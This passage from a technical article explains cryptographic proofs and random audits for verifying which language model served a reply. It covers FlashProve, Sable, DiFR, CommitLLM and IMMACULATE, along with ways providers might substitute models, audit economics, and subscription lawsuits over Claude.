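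Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices in the usual way takes *n*<sup>3</sup> multiplications, while the check takes 3*n*<sup>2</sup>. For *n* = 5,120, the width of the Qwen2.5-32B model that Solberg tested, the counts are 134 billion and 79 million.

The prover must commit to its answer before *r* is chosen. If *r* were fixed in advance as (1, 0), the prover could put any error it liked in the second column. When the two programs exchange messages, the verifier can choose *r* after the prover commits. To make a proof that anyone can check afterwards, the prover instead derives *r* from a hash of everything it has claimed so far (the Fiat–Shamir transform), so changing the false product also changes *r*. The prover can still try different false products in private until one gives a favourable *r*, so the chance of missing an error must be far lower than one half, or even one in two billion.

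### From one product to a whole model

Freivalds' check needs the matrix *B*, which in a language model would be the weights, so a customer without the weights can't run it. A sum-check protocol solves this by reducing a claim about a whole matrix product to a claim about a single number computed from the weights.

The verifier first treats each matrix as a formula. If the rows and columns of *C* have the labels 0 and 1, the formula for the correct product is

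*C*(*x*, *y*) = 19(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) + 22(1 − *x*)*y* + 43*x*(1 − *y*) + 50*xy*

Setting *x* and *y* to 0 or 1 gives back the four entries, but the formula also has a value at every other point. At (2, 3) it equals 100. If the entry 50 were 51 instead, it would equal 106, so one wrong entry changes the value at nearly every point.

*A* and *B* have formulas of the same kind, and the rule for multiplying matrices still holds between them:

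*C*(2, 3) = *A*(2, 0)·*B*(0, 3) + *A*(2, 1)·*B*(1, 3) = 5·8 + 6·10 = 100

The prover now replaces the 0 and 1 in the middle with a variable *t* and sends the resulting polynomial:

*g*(*t*) = *A*(2, *t*)·*B*(*t*, 3) = (5 + *t*)(8 + 2*t*) = 40 + 18*t* + 2*t*<sup>2</sup>

The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 40 + 60 = 100, then picks a random value for *t*, say 4, and computes *g*(4) = 144. To finish, it needs only *A*(2, 4) = 9 and *B*(4, 3) = 16, whose product is also 144.

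A prover that claimed 106 would have to send a different polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106. Two different quadratics agree for at most two values of *t*, so the lie almost certainly leads to a wrong value at a random *t*. The prover then has to lie about *A*(2, 4) or *B*(4, 3) too. For larger matrices, the sum has more terms. Each round of the protocol halves the number of terms, so a sum of 5,120 terms takes 13 rounds.

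The verifier uses the commitment to check the value of *B*. To make the commitment, Sable and FlashProve encode the weights with an error-correcting code, so that even a small change in the weights changes much of the encoded data, and then build a Merkle tree over the result. The prover can then show the value of *B* at a given point, such as *B*(4, 3) = 16, and the verifier spot-checks a few places in the encoded data. If the commitment were an ordinary hash of the weights file, the prover would have to reveal the file to show this value.

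*A* is the input to this layer, so the claim about its value becomes a claim about the previous layer's output. Sable works backwards in this way from the reply to the prompt, which the verifier already knows.

The model also uses functions that aren't sums of products, such as the exponential in the attention step. For these, the provider publishes a table of permitted inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. Sable's method, called LogUp, turns the pairs into single numbers and compares two sums of fractions. Suppose the table contains 1, 4 and 9 and the prover looked up 4, 4 and 9. Then

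1/(*Z* − 4) + 1/(*Z* − 4) + 1/(*Z* − 9) = 2/(*Z* − 4) + 1/(*Z* − 9)

The left side has one fraction per lookup, and the right side has one fraction per table entry, multiplied by the number of times the prover claims to have used that entry. If the prover had used a 5, the left side would contain 1/(*Z* − 5), which no combination of table entries can match at a random *Z*.

Lookups handle rounding too. To show that 1,234 divided by 16 and rounded down is 77, the prover supplies the remainder 2, and the verifier checks that 77 × 16 + 2 = 1,234 and that 2 is in a table of the numbers from 0 to 15.

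Calculating modulo a prime *p* can make false equations look true. Modulo 7, 15 and 1 are the same number, so a careless check would accept 3 × 5 = 1. Solberg therefore proves limits on every intermediate result to keep it below *p*. LogUp has a similar weakness, because the terms for *p* copies of a value that isn't in the table add up to zero, so the check misses them. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens contains about 108 billion lookups, far more than *p*, so the prover divides them into 103 batches of fewer than *p* lookups each.

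### FlashProve

Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype, on 2 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. The prover loads the weights in pieces, so one 80 GB GPU is enough if the machine has about 290 GB of ordinary memory.

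| Step | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Commit to the weights | About 39 minutes, once per 16 million requests or so |
| Download the commitment | 6.5 MB, once |
| Make the proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU |
| Download a proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Verify a proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |

The prover reached its top speed by working on 24 requests at once. Solberg reports that this took 223 seconds, so the proof for any one request took nearly four minutes to arrive. Checking a proof is slow but practical. Extra threads shorten a check by only four seconds, so a customer with many proofs would do better to check several at once, one per thread.

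Anthropic found that proving took about 72 times as much GPU time overall as running the same model with vLLM on eight H100s, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, adds that the comparison was with prompt processing. This uses less GPU time per token than writing a reply, because the model can read a whole prompt in parallel but has to write its reply one token at a time. The ratio of proving time to total serving time should therefore be lower for a request with a long reply. Even at the 94-fold ratio, proving one random request in a thousand would add less than 10% to the GPU time spent on prompts.

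An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Anthropic's technical report as cited in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve proves that many in about nine seconds.

According to Solberg, however, a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token of a reply, the model's most likely next token after a window of up to 1,024 tokens. The provider could generate the rest by any means. An optional setting checks every token, and Ticong reports that it causes no measurable loss of speed. But this setting uses a looser test than "most likely token", and how loose it is depends on limits that somebody has to choose. Generous limits would accept text from a cheaper model whenever the advertised model assigned each token a fairly high probability.

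A reply that stops too early also passes, because it looks like a valid shorter reply. Sable prevents this by proving that the stopping rule was followed. It also proves the random choices made at temperatures above zero, which FlashProve doesn't check. Sable derives its random numbers from the prompt, the commitment and a random value that the customer supplies, so the provider can't keep generating replies and pick the one it prefers. The provider could still refuse to answer until the customer supplies a random value that produces a reply it likes, so Solberg suggests that customers count refusals.

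FlashProve has other restrictions because it is a prototype. It works only with mixture-of-experts models, and it hides the weights but not the architecture. Infobae reports that the time needed to make a proof could also leak information about the weights, a risk that Anthropic left for later. Ticong notes that the repository describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact and that Anthropic has announced no use of it in Claude's commercial services. Anthropic called the work intermediate progress in its announcement.

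Anthropic stated and proved the system's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. According to Infobae, Anthropic wanted precise claims that people could audit, partly because Claude had helped to optimise the system.

The soundness theorem covers the slow verifier, written in Lean, but not the fast one, written in C++, though the two agreed on every test proof. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic warns that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may not match exactly, so someone still has to read the Lean statements by hand.

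The prover has no formal guarantee either. A bug in the prover can't make a correct verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak the weights, because zero knowledge depends on how the prover generates the proof.

### Proving a model that nobody serves

These provers work with integers, while commercial services use floating-point arithmetic, whose results vary with the order of addition. FlashProve therefore proves the output of an integer version of Llama 4 Maverick, built from a compressed 4-bit copy published by a third party.

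The integer version of the model gives noticeably different answers from the floating-point version. Anthropic took 192 replies generated with ordinary floating-point arithmetic and compared every token with the integer model's first choice. Ticong reports that none of the 192 replies matched at every token. The researchers scored these replies without generating full proofs for them, and the mismatches don't suggest that anyone had swapped a model.

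A small disagreement per token is enough to explain this. Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer model preferred a different next token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of Wikipedia text and 9.4% in another. If disagreements in the replies were as common as the lower figure and independent of each other, a reply of 100 tokens would match throughout less than once in a thousand times:

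(1 − 0.068)<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.0009

Under the strict test, then, an honest provider that serves the floating-point model can hardly ever prove a full reply.

Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that an honest provider will sometimes fail to produce a proof, and that whether it fails depends on numbers inside the model that are supposed to stay secret. Each failure therefore reveals a little about those numbers, which Song considers a more fundamental problem than the cost. Song proposes committing to the floating-point model and proving random samples of its calculations within a tolerance.

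Solberg's solution is to serve the integer model itself, so that the reply and the proof come from the same calculation. He wrote a serving program and compared it with SGLang running an 8-bit floating-point version of Qwen2.5-32B on the same GPU. With one request at a time, the integer program was slightly faster, at 27.5 tokens a second against 25.3. But with 32 requests, it generated 21% fewer tokens a second than SGLang and took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts.

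The integer version is also somewhat less accurate. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher than the 16-bit original's, compared with 0.7% higher for the 8-bit floating-point version. Integer versions of two newer Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU and within 1.7 on school mathematics. Many customers could accept that loss, but the model they bought would not be the one tested in the original's published evaluations.

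Song's concern about failed proofs still applies in principle, because Sable's calculation has no defined result when certain numbers leave their permitted range. Solberg found no such cases in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 long sequences meant to provoke them, but an attacker who knew the weights could search more cleverly.

### How the provers compare

Speeds are hard to compare across systems because the models, hardware and claims differ. zkLLM, from 2024, was an early system for models with billions of parameters. Attestable, a start-up, announced $20 million in funding on 11 August. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports that Attestable wrote that people had considered practical zero-knowledge proofs impossible and that it had solved the problem. The company labels its results as alpha, accepts up to 16,000 tokens and uses integers for matrix multiplication.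 Infobae notes that Attestable hasn't published its code, so outsiders can't check its speed or what its proofs cover.

| System | Model | GPU | Tokens proved per second | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | One A100 | 2.6 | The model's calculation, with approximated functions and hidden weights |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, about 17 billion active parameters | One H100 | About 110 | By default one token after a window of up to 1,024, with hidden weights |
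| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 44 for one sequence of 4,096 tokens | The whole reply, including sampling and stopping, without hiding the weights |
| Attestable, self-reported | A different model | One H100 | 53 to 77 | Not open to outside checking |

Solberg adjusts for size by dividing proving time by the number of tokens and the number of active parameters. On this measure, zkLLM took 30.2 picoseconds, FlashProve 0.56, and Sable between 0.48 and 0.75 on the model in the table. On a mixture-of-experts model, Sable took 3.4 to 6.3 picoseconds and FlashProve was clearly better. Sable is Solberg's own system, but he reports this unfavourable result and acknowledges that part of the advantage over zkLLM comes from a newer GPU.

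Longer contexts can be proved, but they cost more. Sable proved a sequence of 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. Solberg estimates that this cost 28 cents in rented GPU time, compared with 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. The longer proof took up 346 MiB and 40 seconds to verify.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from the company Lagrange and several universities for proving language-model inference. The proof covers every step from the prompt's tokens to the choice of the most likely next token. Like Sable, the system uses sum-checks and LogUp. The project's GitHub page lists GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2 as working models. According to the page, proving time also grows more slowly than the size of the model. This can't be true of the whole job for an ordinary dense model, because the prover has to run the model first, which takes time roughly proportional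 to its size.

Recursion could make proofs much smaller. In this method, the prover makes a second proof that the verifier would accept the first. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies recursion to a version of DeepSeek's model and produces proofs of constant size. Solberg has built one component of a recursive version of Sable and estimates that the hashing part would add 3 to 6% to the proving time, but much of the rest hasn't been built yet.

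### Which model the commitment fixes

A valid proof shows that the reply came from the committed weights, but not what those weights are. If the provider is the only source of the commitment, it can commit to a cheap model, present it as a more expensive one and still produce valid proofs.

The customer therefore needs to get the weights commitment from someone other than the provider, along with a hash of the lookup tables, rounding steps and other constants. Solberg's verifier requires this hash because a provider that chose its own tables could change the model's behaviour without changing the weights. If the model is open, anyone can compute both values from the public files instead of trusting someone else's.

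FlashProve's commitment is harder to check in this way because it includes secret random values that hide the weights, as a salt hides a system prompt. An outsider can't recompute it even when the weights are public. The commitment also lasts for only about 16 million requests, because each batch of proofs uses up some of the hidden randomness. One H100 would take almost five years to prove that many full-length requests, but a thousand H100s would take less than two days. When the randomness runs out, the provider has to publish a new commitment, and the customer has to find out whether it covers the same weights. Stopping a provider from changing models at that point would require a further proof that the two commitments cover the same weights, or a trusted party that checks each new one.

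A provider can deceive users even when the architecture is agreed. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) considers services that publish their architecture but keep the weights secret behind a commitment. A dishonest provider announces a large model, builds a smaller one inside it, and fills the remaining space with "ghost weights", which are part of the official calculation but contribute nothing of substance to the answer. It then commits to all the weights. The proofs are valid because the committed weights did produce the reply, and nobody can distinguish these proofs from those for a genuine large model.

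The proof remains sound under this attack, because it doesn't cover whether all the weights are useful. But the attack refutes the common assumption that a proof of inference also proves computational effort, an assumption the paper finds in material from several blockchain companies. The attack fails for an open model, because the hollow weights would have a different commitment from the published ones. A customer who pays for the size of a secret model can't make this comparison, but an auditor with access to the weights could look for parts of the model that can be removed without lowering its scores.

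A customer who cares about performance can ask for evidence that ties the commitment to test results. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) describes a method in which the provider runs the committed model on a set of test questions, proves that the model produced each answer, and packages the proofs with the score. Later, a customer can challenge the provider to prove that a particular reply came from the same weights. A hollow model can pass these checks, but its score will be limited to what its smaller working part can achieve.

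An evaluator should choose fresh questions after the provider publishes its commitment, because a provider that sees the questions first can train the model on them. The evaluator can run safety tests the same way, without seeing the weights. The filters and routing around the model would need separate evidence.

Proving a full evaluation takes a lot of computation but is now feasible. The 2024 work demonstrated its method only on small transformers. The version of the GSM8K mathematics test that Solberg used has 1,319 questions, with worked examples in each prompt. The prompts total 1.75 million tokens and average about 1,330 tokens each, which is too long for FlashProve's window. At Sable's rate of 44 tokens a second, one GPU would need about 11 hours to prove the prompts, and more time to prove the answers.

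It takes less computation to evaluate the model inside attested hardware, as in the clean room that McCann-Sayles and Verma describe, and have the attested program compute the commitment from the weights it has just tested. The customer would then rely on the hardware only during the evaluation, and could check each later reply that comes with a cryptographic proof by verifying that proof.

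## Commitments checked by random audit

When proving every reply is impractical, a provider can commit to some evidence about each one and let a checker examine a random few. The provider sends the commitment, often just a hash, with each reply, and the checker chooses which replies to examine only after receiving it. The provider then reveals the evidence for those replies, and the checker tests whether it fits the advertised model. An honest provider does little extra work because most of the evidence is never opened. A provider that cheats risks being caught on any reply because it doesn't know which ones the checker will pick.

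### How many audits it takes

Suppose a provider cheats on a share *f* of its replies, and a check recognises a cheated reply with probability *d*. One random check then catches the provider with probability *fd*. The chance that *m* independent checks all miss is (1 − *fd*)<sup>*m*</sup>, so the chance of catching it at least once is

1 − (1 − *fd*)<sup>*m*</sup>

If the provider cheats on 1% of replies (*f* = 0.01) and a check always detects cheating (*d* = 1), 300 checks have about a 95% chance of catching it, since 0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 0.05. If it cheats on 0.01% of replies, the same confidence requires about 30,000 checks. In general, 95% confidence requires roughly 3/(*fd*) checks.

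The number of checks doesn't depend on how many requests the service handles, so the overhead per request is very small for a large service. It grows as 1/*f*, while the number of replies that most output tests need grows as 1/*f*². Those tests compare averages over many replies, whereas an audit produces a result for each reply it examines.

### Rerunning an open model

A checker who holds the weights can run the finished reply through its own copy of the model. According to *DiFR*, this is often three to five times as fast as writing the reply.

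TOPLOC (Ong et al., 2025) requires the provider to record part of the model's internal state. The provider takes the 128 largest values in the last hidden layer and encodes them and their positions as a polynomial to save space, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The checker recomputes the values and accepts the record if the two sets are close enough.

TOPLOC uses one threshold for all models, and *DiFR* reports that this threshold fails to detect small deviations such as quantisation. *DiFR* also reports that classifiers trained separately for each model on TOPLOC's records recognised 4-bit copies from relatively few tokens, so the records do contain enough information to detect them.

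All such fingerprints show only that the real model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. A host can write the reply with a cheap model, then run the real model over the finished text and record genuine values. *DiFR* argues that this removes the incentive to cheat, since the host still has to run the real model. But by the paper's figures, reading a text may cost only a fifth to a third as much as writing it. A host whose cheap model costs a tenth as much as the real one would then pass while spending 30 to 43% of what it would cost to write the reply with the real model.

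The main method in *DiFR*, Token-DiFR, closes this gap by fixing the randomness. Many serving programs choose a token by adding a random number *g*<sub>i</sub> to each token's score *ℓ*<sub>i</sub> and taking the largest total:

*ℓ*<sub>i</sub> + *T*·*g*<sub>i</sub>

where *T* is the temperature. If both sides use the same random seed, they get the same *g*<sub>i</sub>, so the checker knows which token the real model should have picked. Suppose that at temperature 1 "yes" scores 5.0 with a random number of 0.3, and "no" scores 4.6 with 1.1. The totals are 5.3 and 5.7, so the reply should contain "no". If it contains "yes", the checker records a shortfall of 0.4. Rounding on an honest server sometimes causes small shortfalls, so the checker averages them over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs.

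The provider records nothing extra, because the reply is the evidence. It must accept a seed, ideally one the customer chooses. No seed is needed at temperature zero, so anyone can already check an open model this way, although a host could handle temperature-zero requests more faithfully than others.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million tokens for each setup. Over 98% of an honest provider's tokens matched the checker's exactly. With 300 tokens, Token-DiFR could separate 4-bit copies from honest runs almost perfectly while flagging at most 1% of honest batches. It usually needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, storing the KV cache (the model's working memory of earlier tokens) in 8-bit form. A host with a 4-bit copy could adjust its temperature to pass a simpler test based on average probabilities, but Token-DiFR still detected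 the copy.

The results were worse when the checker had to accept several kinds of honest hardware. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the basic method then failed to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, though other ways of combining the scores helped. Running this model with one ordinary software library instead of vLLM made about as much difference as using the 8-bit cache. The researchers left that library out of their main honest group. Including it would have required a tolerance wide enough to accept the 8-bit cache as well. The main tests also left out copies with 8-bit weights, which output tests mostly miss.

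A companion method, Activation-DiFR, has the provider send a compressed version of the model's internal state. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and sent 25 to 75% less data than earlier fingerprints. Like TOPLOC, however, it doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens.

### Checking parts of the computation

A checker can avoid rerunning the whole model by testing parts of the provider's recorded calculation. LambdaClass' *CommitLLM* does this for open models. The provider returns a receipt that commits it to the calculation, the prompt, the settings, the random numbers and the token count. When challenged, the provider opens the tokens and layers the checker asks for.

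CommitLLM checks the large matrix products with Freivalds' method, using a secret vector *r* that the checker reuses. The checker computes *rW* once from the public weights, and for each product *y* = *Wx* it only has to test whether *r*·*y* equals (*rW*)·*x*. With *W* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and *r* = (1, 1), *rW* is (4, 6). For *x* = (5, 7), the correct *y* is (19, 43), and both sides equal 62. The checker must keep *r* secret because a provider that knew it could report a wrong product that passes the test, such as (20, 42), which also adds up to 62.

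These checks are exact up to a negligible chance of error. The attention step is harder to check because GPUs don't reproduce it bit for bit, so CommitLLM recomputes it and allows a small difference. On 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, more than 99.8% of the recomputed values were within one rounding step of the provider's, and the largest differences were eight or nine steps. LambdaClass doesn't report any trial attacks in the project's README, so the support for detection is mathematical rather than experimental.

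Recording the calculation adds 12 to 14% to generation time. Building the commitment adds further overhead, which LambdaClass measures separately and describes as larger, so the total slowdown is higher. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, which developed the protocol with LambdaClass, quotes only the 12 to 14% in its announcement. Checking is fast. For Llama 70B, a routine audit of ten layers takes about 1.3 milliseconds per token on an ordinary processor, and a full audit of one token takes about 10 milliseconds. Llama 70B has 80 layers, so if only one had been tampered with, a random selection of ten would include it one time in eight. With *d* = 1/8 and *f* = 1%, the formula gives about 2,400 routine audits instead of 300.

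*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks even less. The provider commits to every activation (the value an artificial neuron produces). The checker picks a random neuron in the last layer and tests whether its value follows from its inputs and the committed weights. The checker then picks one of those inputs at random and repeats the test, working back to the prompt. Picking random neurons separately would work less well, because similar models differ little in their early layers.

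Committing to a run of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof on the same computer. The evidence is larger, at about 3.4 MB instead of 183 kB, and it reveals some of the weights.

Anchuri and colleagues compared the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B on 25 texts to see whether the test can distinguish similar models. The average difference rose from 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last. They also tried to forge activations that fit the real model. Across about 3.5 million paths, the closest forgery had a distance of 0.373, where zero would be a perfect fit. These experiments don't establish what tolerance would work in practice, because that also depends on how much two honest runs can differ on different chips. The Llama comparisons also didn't include a quantised copy.

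The method is weak against small, deliberate changes. If a provider alters one value in a layer with *N* neurons, a single path finds it with probability at most 1/*N*. Llama 2's last layer has 32,000 entries, one for each possible token, and raising one of them is enough to change the next word. By the formula, detecting that change with 95% confidence takes about 96,000 paths. Anchuri and colleagues leave open how to protect against arbitrary cheating when the model is a language model.

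They also describe a version with two competing servers, at least one of which is honest. If the servers disagree, the checker compares their commitments to each half of the calculation, then keeps halving the part that differs until one step remains. For a calculation with a billion steps, this takes about 30 rounds, and the checker recomputes only the disputed step. This version would presumably need deterministic kernels, because otherwise two honest servers could disagree.

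### Auditing a secret model

None of these methods suits a provider that won't reveal any of its weights. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which only the provider needs the weights. The provider publishes a commitment to the full-precision model. For each reply, it records the scores used to choose each token and, in a mixture-of-experts model, each sub-network. It sends a hash of this record with the reply. The auditor poses as a customer and asks for a proof after receiving the reply and hash.

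The proof reruns the full-precision model but forces it to output the same tokens as the recorded run, so that one early difference doesn't change everything after it. At each step it measures the distance between the two runs' token probabilities. If one run gives two tokens 60% and 40% and the other gives them 50% each, the distance is 0.1. With Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps for honest 16-bit serving, 1.7% for an 8-bit copy and 11% for the much smaller 8B model. The auditor flags a reply if too many of its steps exceed a set distance.

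The tests covered four models, including Qwen3-32B and two mixture-of-experts models. A single audit detected a reply from a smaller substitute 42 to 99% of the time, but a reply from an 8-bit copy only 1.3 to 10.3% of the time. If the provider serves the 8-bit copy to everyone (*f* = 1), about 230 audits give 95% confidence even at the lowest detection rate (*d* = 1.3%). This makes random audit the most promising of these methods against 8-bit copies of a secret model.

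Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests. With *d* = 1%, they need about 3,000 audits for a 95% chance of at least one alarm. An honest provider may occasionally trigger an alarm too, so they reject a provider only after four alarms in one day's 3,000 audits. This lowers a cheating provider's chance of being caught on a given day to about 35%, but it would almost certainly be caught within a month.

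How well this rule protects honest providers depends on how often honest replies trigger alarms, which nobody has measured. Guo and colleagues estimate the rate at less than one in 100,000. They tested only thousands of replies and saw no false alarms, so they extrapolated the rate from the shape of the data. If the true rate were one in 1,000, they would have a 5% chance of seeing no alarms in 3,000 honest replies. At that rate, an honest provider would break the four-alarm rule as often as the cheat in their example.

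Keeping the records reduced throughput by 0.3 to 1.0%. Proving an audited reply took 400 to 900 times as long as generating it. At 3,000 audits a day, a service with a billion daily requests would spend less than 0.3% as long on proofs as on generating replies, while a host with 100,000 daily requests would spend at least 12 times as long.

The prototype made its proofs inside Intel's TDX, so its results depend on the attestation that DDRop can forge, even though the paper's abstract describes auditing "without trusted hardware". A zero-knowledge proof could replace TDX but would require much more computation. The audit also covers the number of tokens billed, including hidden reasoning tokens, which can't be counted by testing outputs. Guo and colleagues support this part with a mathematical argument but didn't test it.

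*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool from research on how models work internally. An SAE rewrites a model's internal state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. For each token, the provider records the 32 strongest features at one layer and commits to them in a Merkle tree. The checker opens a few random tokens and compares their features with reference values from 96 published prompts.

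Liu tested Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B against 17 substitutes, some trained to imitate the real model's features. The checks rejected all 17, although the best imitation of Qwen scored only 2.8 times the rejection threshold. The substitutes were different or adapted models, and none was simply a quantised copy.

Liu set the threshold at the highest score among the 112 honest runs on Qwen, so none of those runs could exceed it and raise a false alarm. By Liu's own calculation, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.6%, which would mean about 80 false alarms in 3,000 audits. Audits also seem to need the published prompts, because the reference values describe the model's state on those prompts. A provider could therefore run the real model whenever it recognised one of them. Liu suggests secret prompts as future work.

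| Design | What the provider records | Who can check | Cost to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | The largest values in the last hidden layer | Anyone with the weights | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, and about 8% overhead according to Liu |
| Token-DiFR | Nothing beyond the reply and seed | Anyone with the weights | None |
| CommitLLM | The calculation, settings and random numbers | Anyone with a key made from the public weights | 12–14% during generation, plus the commitment |
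| Anchuri and colleagues | Every activation | Anyone with a commitment to the weights | 5.8 ms for a run of Llama-2-7B |
| Guo and colleagues | The scores behind each choice | An auditor without the weights | 0.3–1.0% of throughput, plus 400–900 times the serving time for each audited reply |
| Liu | 32 features per token at one layer | Anyone with the reference values | 18.5% for one request at a time, at most 2.1% for 32 |

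### Choosing what to audit

An earlier scheme, SVIP, requests a fingerprint after the host has replied, so a host can serve a cheaper model and run the real one only when a fingerprint is requested. Liu simulated this with 11 substitute models, and all 11 passed. When the host had to commit to the substitute's features before the request, the checks caught all 11. A host can still pass by running both models and committing to the real model's features. Liu found that this took only 3% less time than running the real model honestly, but measured it on a single setup and doesn't claim that the figure holds elsewhere.

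The provider must also be unable to predict or influence which replies are audited. Deriving the sample from a hash of the commitment, as the proofs in the previous section do with their random vectors, would let the provider influence it. If 1% of the replies in a batch are cheated and 100 replies are audited, the sample contains no cheated replies 37% of the time. The provider could keep making trivial changes to the batch and rehashing it, then publish the first version that passes, usually within three tries. The checker should therefore draw the sample itself, after receiving the commitments.

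An audit by someone posing as a customer is reliable only if the provider can't tell the auditor from real customers. If the provider commits to every reply, customers can instead submit their own past replies for audit, and the provider will have committed to those before anyone chose them. The provider must then keep its records for as long as customers may request audits. Guo and colleagues estimate about 1 KB per token, so a service that generates a trillion tokens a day would store a petabyte for each day it had to cover. Missing records must count as failed audits, or a provider could delete the ones that would expose it.

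Random sampling offers almost no protection to a single important reply. If a provider alters one reply out of a billion and an auditor examines 3,000, the chance that the sample includes the altered reply is three in a million. The customer can ask for an audit of that reply, and the chance of detecting the change is then *d*. But *d* may be low for a small change. Guo and colleagues flag a reply by its share of suspicious steps, and Token-DiFR averages over tokens and caps extreme values. Changing "approve" to "reject" in a reply of 500 tokens affects only one step, or 0.2% of the reply, so either method could miss it.

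When the answer is one word, the provider may be able to get the answer it wants without breaking the rules. Sable requires the customer's input when the random seed is drawn. In the procedure that Guo and colleagues describe, the server draws the seed alone, so it can keep trying new seeds until the model gives that answer. If the real model would output "reject" 5% of the time, the server needs about 20 seeds, on average, to get a "reject".

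### When a penalty is enough

Anchuri and colleagues argue that severe penalties can deter a rational provider even if each check is unlikely to catch it. How large the penalty must be depends on what the provider gains. Let *g* be the gain from one cheated reply, *a* the probability that someone audits that reply, and *P* the penalty. A provider that cheats until somebody catches it gets away with about 1/(*ad*) replies on average, so cheating loses money if

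*P* > *g*/(*ad*)

Suppose a provider saves one cent per reply by substituting a smaller model, auditors check one reply in 10,000, and each check has a 50% chance of catching the substitution. The provider would serve about 20,000 substituted replies on average before being caught, saving $200, so any penalty above $200 would make the substitution unprofitable. If the substitute is an 8-bit copy that each check has only a 1.3% chance of catching, and the saving per reply is the same, the penalty would have to exceed about $7,700. Losing one large customer would cost most providers more than either amount.

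Anchuri and colleagues also suggest that customers could pay only for replies that pass a check. This is a much weaker deterrent, because a provider caught cheating loses only the price of one reply. If a reply costs two cents and cheating saves the provider one cent, *ad* has to be above one half, so the customer would have to check most replies with a fairly reliable test.

A very large penalty for a single alarm would also punish honest providers. Even at the false-alarm rate that Guo and colleagues hope for, 3,000 audits a day would produce about 11 false alarms a year. It is fairer to treat an alarm as a reason for closer examination and to impose the penalty only after repeated alarms or an exact check, though this lets a dishonest provider go unpunished for longer.

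Penalties stop deterring cheating when a single reply is worth a great deal. Suppose a model's assessment decides a takeover bid, and somebody would gain $1 million by changing it. With the same audit rate and *d* = 0.5, the penalty would have to exceed $20 billion, which hardly any provider could pay. A dishonest employee might also take a bribe and leave the company to pay the penalty. For a decision of that size, the customer needs to verify the reply before acting on it, using a check that would detect a single changed word.

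## Writing contracts that depend on an identified model

A contract can require the checks described above and specify who pays if one fails. Some identifiers are stable only because people promise to keep them that way. Ristea and Mavroudis cite the Digital Object Identifier (DOI), a permanent label for documents such as academic papers. A central registry links each DOI to its document, and social and contractual commitments keep that link working. A provider could make a model name stable in the same way.

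Two kinds of agreement need a promise that a particular model will answer. In a service contract, the provider agrees to use a certain model, and a customer who gets a different one has received less than it paid for. In a model-decided agreement, two parties let a model's answer determine what one owes the other. If the wrong model answers, the wrong party may have to pay, and a refund of the API fee would do little to make up for that loss.

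### Standard terms and the Claude lawsuits

Most customers accept whatever terms the provider offers. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are a contract with each user and include its Acceptable Use Policy. Anthropic's promise to keep the same weights behind a model name is in its developer documentation. A customer who wants to enforce that promise should attach a dated copy of the documentation to the contract rather than assume it is already included.

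Subscriptions leave the provider more freedom. Claude's sign-up pages, as reproduced in *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* (2026), included the line "Price and plans are subject to change at Anthropic's discretion". The consumer terms require disputes to be heard in San Francisco courts under California law.

Subscribers have tested these terms in several proposed class actions, one of which concerns the quality of the service. According to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026), subscriber Isabelo Pascual alleges that Anthropic charged full price but delivered less than customers had paid for. His complaint cites a change on 26 March 2026 that used up session limits faster at busy hours, and faults in Claude Code that Anthropic acknowledged that spring. Anthropic reset the limits, and on 6 May it raised them and dropped the busy-hours rule,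 but Pascual alleges that nobody got a refund for the earlier weeks. Varona's *Anthropic Users Want Payback For 'Degraded' Claude Service* (2026) reports an allegation, apparently from the same case, that Anthropic's "backend decisions" degraded the product.

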